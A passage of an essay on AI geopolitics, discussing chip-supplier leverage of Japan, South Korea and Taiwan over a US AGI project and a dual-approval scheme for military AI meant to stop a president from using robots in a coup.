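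Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have some leverage over the United States. The proposal for an international project includes a scenario in which they and other suppliers threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment if the United States builds AGI alone. South Korea makes memory chips that AI servers need, and Japan supplies materials and machinery to chipmakers around the world. But countries that rely on American troops would find it hard to carry out such a threat, and the proposal acknowledges that many of the demands look unlikely today.

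An ally could avoid relying on a single developer for military AI by having its army use a domestic system and a foreign one, and requiring both to approve any operation inside the country. A Korean president could not then send robots to the Assembly with only his own developer's help, and an American company could not send them at all. But the army would have to exempt a war with North Korea from this requirement, because no general would want to wait for a foreign company's software before returning fire. The president could then try to describe a coup as part of that war, much as Yoon cited pro-North Korean forces when he declared martial law.
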